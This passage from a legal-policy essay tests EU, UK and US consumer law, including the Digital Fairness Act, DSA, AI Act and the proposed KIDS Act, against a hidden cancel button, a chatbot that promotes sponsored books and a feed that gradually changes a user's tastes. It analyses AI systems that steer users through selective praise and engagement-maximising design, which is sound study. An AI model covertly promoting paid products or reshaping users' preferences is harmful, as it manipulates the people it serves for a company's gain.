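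Two articles deal directly with AI. Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions, and requires an off switch for most of them. Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether the agent must ask before every purchase, only before some, or never. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the user chose.

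Article 26 is the most specific new rule on paid promotion by AI, but it would not cover many chatbots. It would cover a bookshop assistant that can place the order itself, but not one that only recommends books, which would fall under older rules on hidden advertising.

### Applying the tests to the three cases

| Law | Hidden cancel button | Chatbot promoting sponsored books | Feed that changes tastes over a year |
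|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive and UK Act | Unfair if it keeps people paying | Unfair if it hides the payments; doubtful once it discloses them | Mostly escapes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Usually left to the directive | Usually left to the directive | Possible for a manipulative interface, but not for a change of taste alone |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Doesn't apply without AI | Harm usually too small | Harm may be large enough, but the technique and its effect are hard to prove |
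| US federal law | Breaks the 2010 subscription law | Deceptive if it looks like independent advice | Mostly escapes |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Banned design | Confirmation required if the chatbot can buy | Off switch for some features |

A long cancellation process is easy to judge because everyone can agree on what the customer wanted. A court can compare how many people cancel through the long process with how many cancel through a short one. If fewer people cancel through the long process, the difference shows how much it distorted customers' choices.

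The chatbot is a harder case. EU law already prohibits presenting search results without disclosing paid placement, and an answer to "Which thriller should I read?" arguably counts as a search result. American regulators have long treated advertising that looks like independent advice as deceptive. So the bookshop has to disclose the payments. If it does, it is probably within the law, even though "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the chatbot's success in the book-shopping experiment.

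An authority could still argue that the chatbot left out facts that readers needed. Mentioning every flaw in rival books and none in the sponsored ones might be a misleading omission. The claim would be weak if the chatbot only described the rivals flatly, because no law requires a shop to be equally enthusiastic about everything it sells. An experiment could show that the flat descriptions changed people's choices, but the authority would also have to explain why the descriptions were unfair.

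### Why a year of small changes mostly escapes

Suppose an evening of reading is worth €3.00 to Ana, and on 1 January an evening of scrolling would be worth €2.00. At first she reads every evening and looks at the feed only at lunch. Each lunchtime adds half a cent to the value she puts on an evening of scrolling. On day 201 that value reaches €3.005, and she starts scrolling in the evenings. By the end of the year she has spent 165 evenings scrolling.

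An authority could apply the legal test one day at a time, checking whether her decision would change without that day's influence. On day 201, scrolling would be worth €3.00 to her again, the same as reading, and she might have stayed with her book. On every other evening, she would have made the same decision without that day's half cent. In the whole year, the authority would find one changed decision worth almost nothing.

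The authority could instead compare Ana's year with one in which she never saw the feed, and would then find 165 changed decisions. The directive doesn't rule this out. Sibony and colleagues point out that the proposed Digital Fairness Act would confirm what EU lawyers already accepted, that continuing to use a service counts as a decision. But the authority would have to estimate what Ana would have wanted in December without the feed, with all the problems of estimating a no-AI baseline. It can avoid this for the cancel button by assuming that customers want the same thing whichever page they see.

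Even with a good estimate, the authority must also show that the feed impaired Ana's ability to make an informed decision. But by December she knows exactly what an evening of scrolling is like, and prefers it. The feed changed her ranking of the options without making her any worse at choosing between them. In terms of the earlier shoe example, European and British consumer law works well against a company that changes $p$, the probabilities a buyer believes, but does little when only $u$, the buyer's values, has changed.

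The American unfairness test has a similar problem. Ana could have closed her account, so a company would argue she could reasonably have avoided any injury. It would also count the evenings she enjoyed as benefits. Those evenings were a loss by her January tastes, but the statute gives no reason to use those tastes instead of her December ones.

There is a plainer obstacle too. An authority has to prove its case, and solid evidence that feeds change tastes is still missing.

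Some rules avoid these difficulties because they don't compare decisions. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the duties on risk through its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The duty to reduce risks can cover a feed whose effects build up slowly. But it only concerns harm, so a feed that changed Ana's tastes and left her healthy and content would still comply.

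The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would come closest to preventing the change itself. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that social networks and video services would have to switch off, by default, recommendations based on implicit engagement signals for users under 18. The proposal also includes safeguards against AI designs likely to create emotional dependence. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies it and the Digital Fairness Act as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Adoption is unlikely before 2028, and neither rule would protect an adult such as Ana.

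### Whether such laws respect consumer sovereignty

The best case for these laws is that they protect people's ability to choose and leave the choice to them. The settlement over Prime didn't ban Prime or declare it a waste of money. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said it brings most such cases "not to second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions" but to remove obstacles to making them freely. The European test likewise uses what the consumer would have decided as its benchmark, not what an official would have recommended. On this view, someone who believes in consumer sovereignty should want dark patterns banned, since an acceptance rate of 42% is weak evidence of what people want if a plain question produces 11%.

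Critics can reply that regulators partly create the benchmark themselves. The average consumer doesn't exist, so someone must decide how careful this person is and which influences they can be expected to resist. A choice often can't be presented neutrally either. Luguri and Strahilevitz could compare their dark patterns with a plain choice between accepting and declining, but a shop has to put one product at the top of the page. If a regulator can call any effective arrangement a distortion, it can end up choosing the products.

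This objection is weak against a ban on hidden cancel buttons, which help only the company, but stronger when people like the feature. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered switching off attention-maximising features by default, and rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. She replies that enjoying a service is little evidence that we want companies to keep testing how to hold us there longer than we intended. Of the people who responded to the Commission's consultation and supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features off by default.

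That figure comes from a self-selected group, but the argument for default-off doesn't depend on it. Ana can have autoplay under either rule, but the default determines who has to change the setting. People often keep the default they are given, so a default of "on" lets the company choose for anyone who doesn't think about it. Default-off interferes only mildly, because Ana still has the final say. The KIDS Act's ban on personal accounts for children under 15 on services with certain risky features interferes much more. It openly replaces children's choices, so it needs a justification based on their welfare or immaturity.

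A law against changing tastes would be harder to reconcile with consumer sovereignty than any of these. To enforce it, an official would have to judge Ana's welfare by her January tastes rather than her December ones. The same law could also apply to a publisher who gave her a taste for Russian novels. Yet doing nothing doesn't leave the matter to Ana either, because the company keeps influencing her December tastes and then cites them as the standard for judging her welfare. Lawmakers can avoid ranking her tastes by regulating companies' conduct, though the remedies differ considerably in how well they do this.

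### Disclosure, bans, cooling-off periods and loyalty

Disclosure is the least intrusive remedy, and the most useful against false beliefs. A notice that publishers pay for recommendations corrects a mistake about why the chatbot is praising a book. Disclosure works badly when people understand the notice and still find the praise persuasive. For the feed, a truthful notice would have to be something like "using this may change what you enjoy", which is too general to be useful because it is also true of libraries. Disclosure to regulators and researchers has more promise, because they can study effects that no single user could notice. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but this doesn't let them assign people to different feeds.

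Bans work best on designs that are easy to describe and have no good use. The proposed EU list meets this standard for tricks such as fake notifications. But a list covers only the tactics on it, and software that writes a new message for every user can find others. The Commission's power to add entries would help, though an AI system can change its tactics faster than the Commission can change the list. A general ban on manipulation covers new tactics but revives arguments over what people would otherwise have decided. Combining a list with a general ban works better than using either alone.

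Cooling-off periods give passing enthusiasm time to fade. In *Compass Banca*, the Court accepted that once an authority has found a practice unfair, it may require a reasonable gap between signing for a loan and signing for insurance, unless a less restrictive measure would work as well. Such a gap suits a sale that depended on a persuasive conversation. But part of the conversation's effect can last for months, so a two-week period would help only some of the people who would eventually regret a purchase.

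Britain's new subscription rules, due in January 2027, also have a gap for digital services. Subscription Compass' *Digital subscriptions and apps* explains that under the draft regulations, people who buy only digital content can lose the initial right to cancel once the supply begins, if they have agreed to this and acknowledged it. Many people will agree because they want to start watching that evening. A cooling-off period also doesn't protect people from gradual change over a year. By the time Ana's tastes have changed, hers will have ended long ago, and if she were given a new one, she would judge the subscription by her new tastes.

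A duty of loyalty would require a service to put its user's interests before its own, as a lawyer must. The Legal 500 article interprets Article 26 as creating such a duty, because an agent with a financial conflict has to stop and ask its user. The article predicts that this will favour agents funded by subscriptions, which could act alone, over those funded by commissions, which would have to interrupt their users. American law may be moving towards a similar idea of whom an agent serves. In August 2026 a federal appeals court set aside an order that Amazon had obtained against Perplexity's shopping agent, holding that, on the evidence before it, the user directing the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems.

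Changing the seller's incentives is more promising than adding another label, but Article 26 only partly changes them. A user who wants to finish a purchase quickly may confirm a sponsored suggestion without much thought. The rule also concerns payments for particular purchases. A feed that earns money from the time Ana spends on it creates a conflict of interest that lasts all evening, and there is no single contract for her to confirm.

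A broader duty could cover that conflict, but a duty to "act in Ana's interests" would again raise the question of whether to judge those interests by her wants before or after the feed changed them. If the duty meant serving her current wants, a feed that had produced those wants would satisfy it. A narrower duty would prohibit a company from training its software on any score that it can raise by changing its users, unless they asked for the change. An inspector could check this by examining how the company trains and selects its software, without having to decide whether Ana's new taste for scrolling is good or bad for her.
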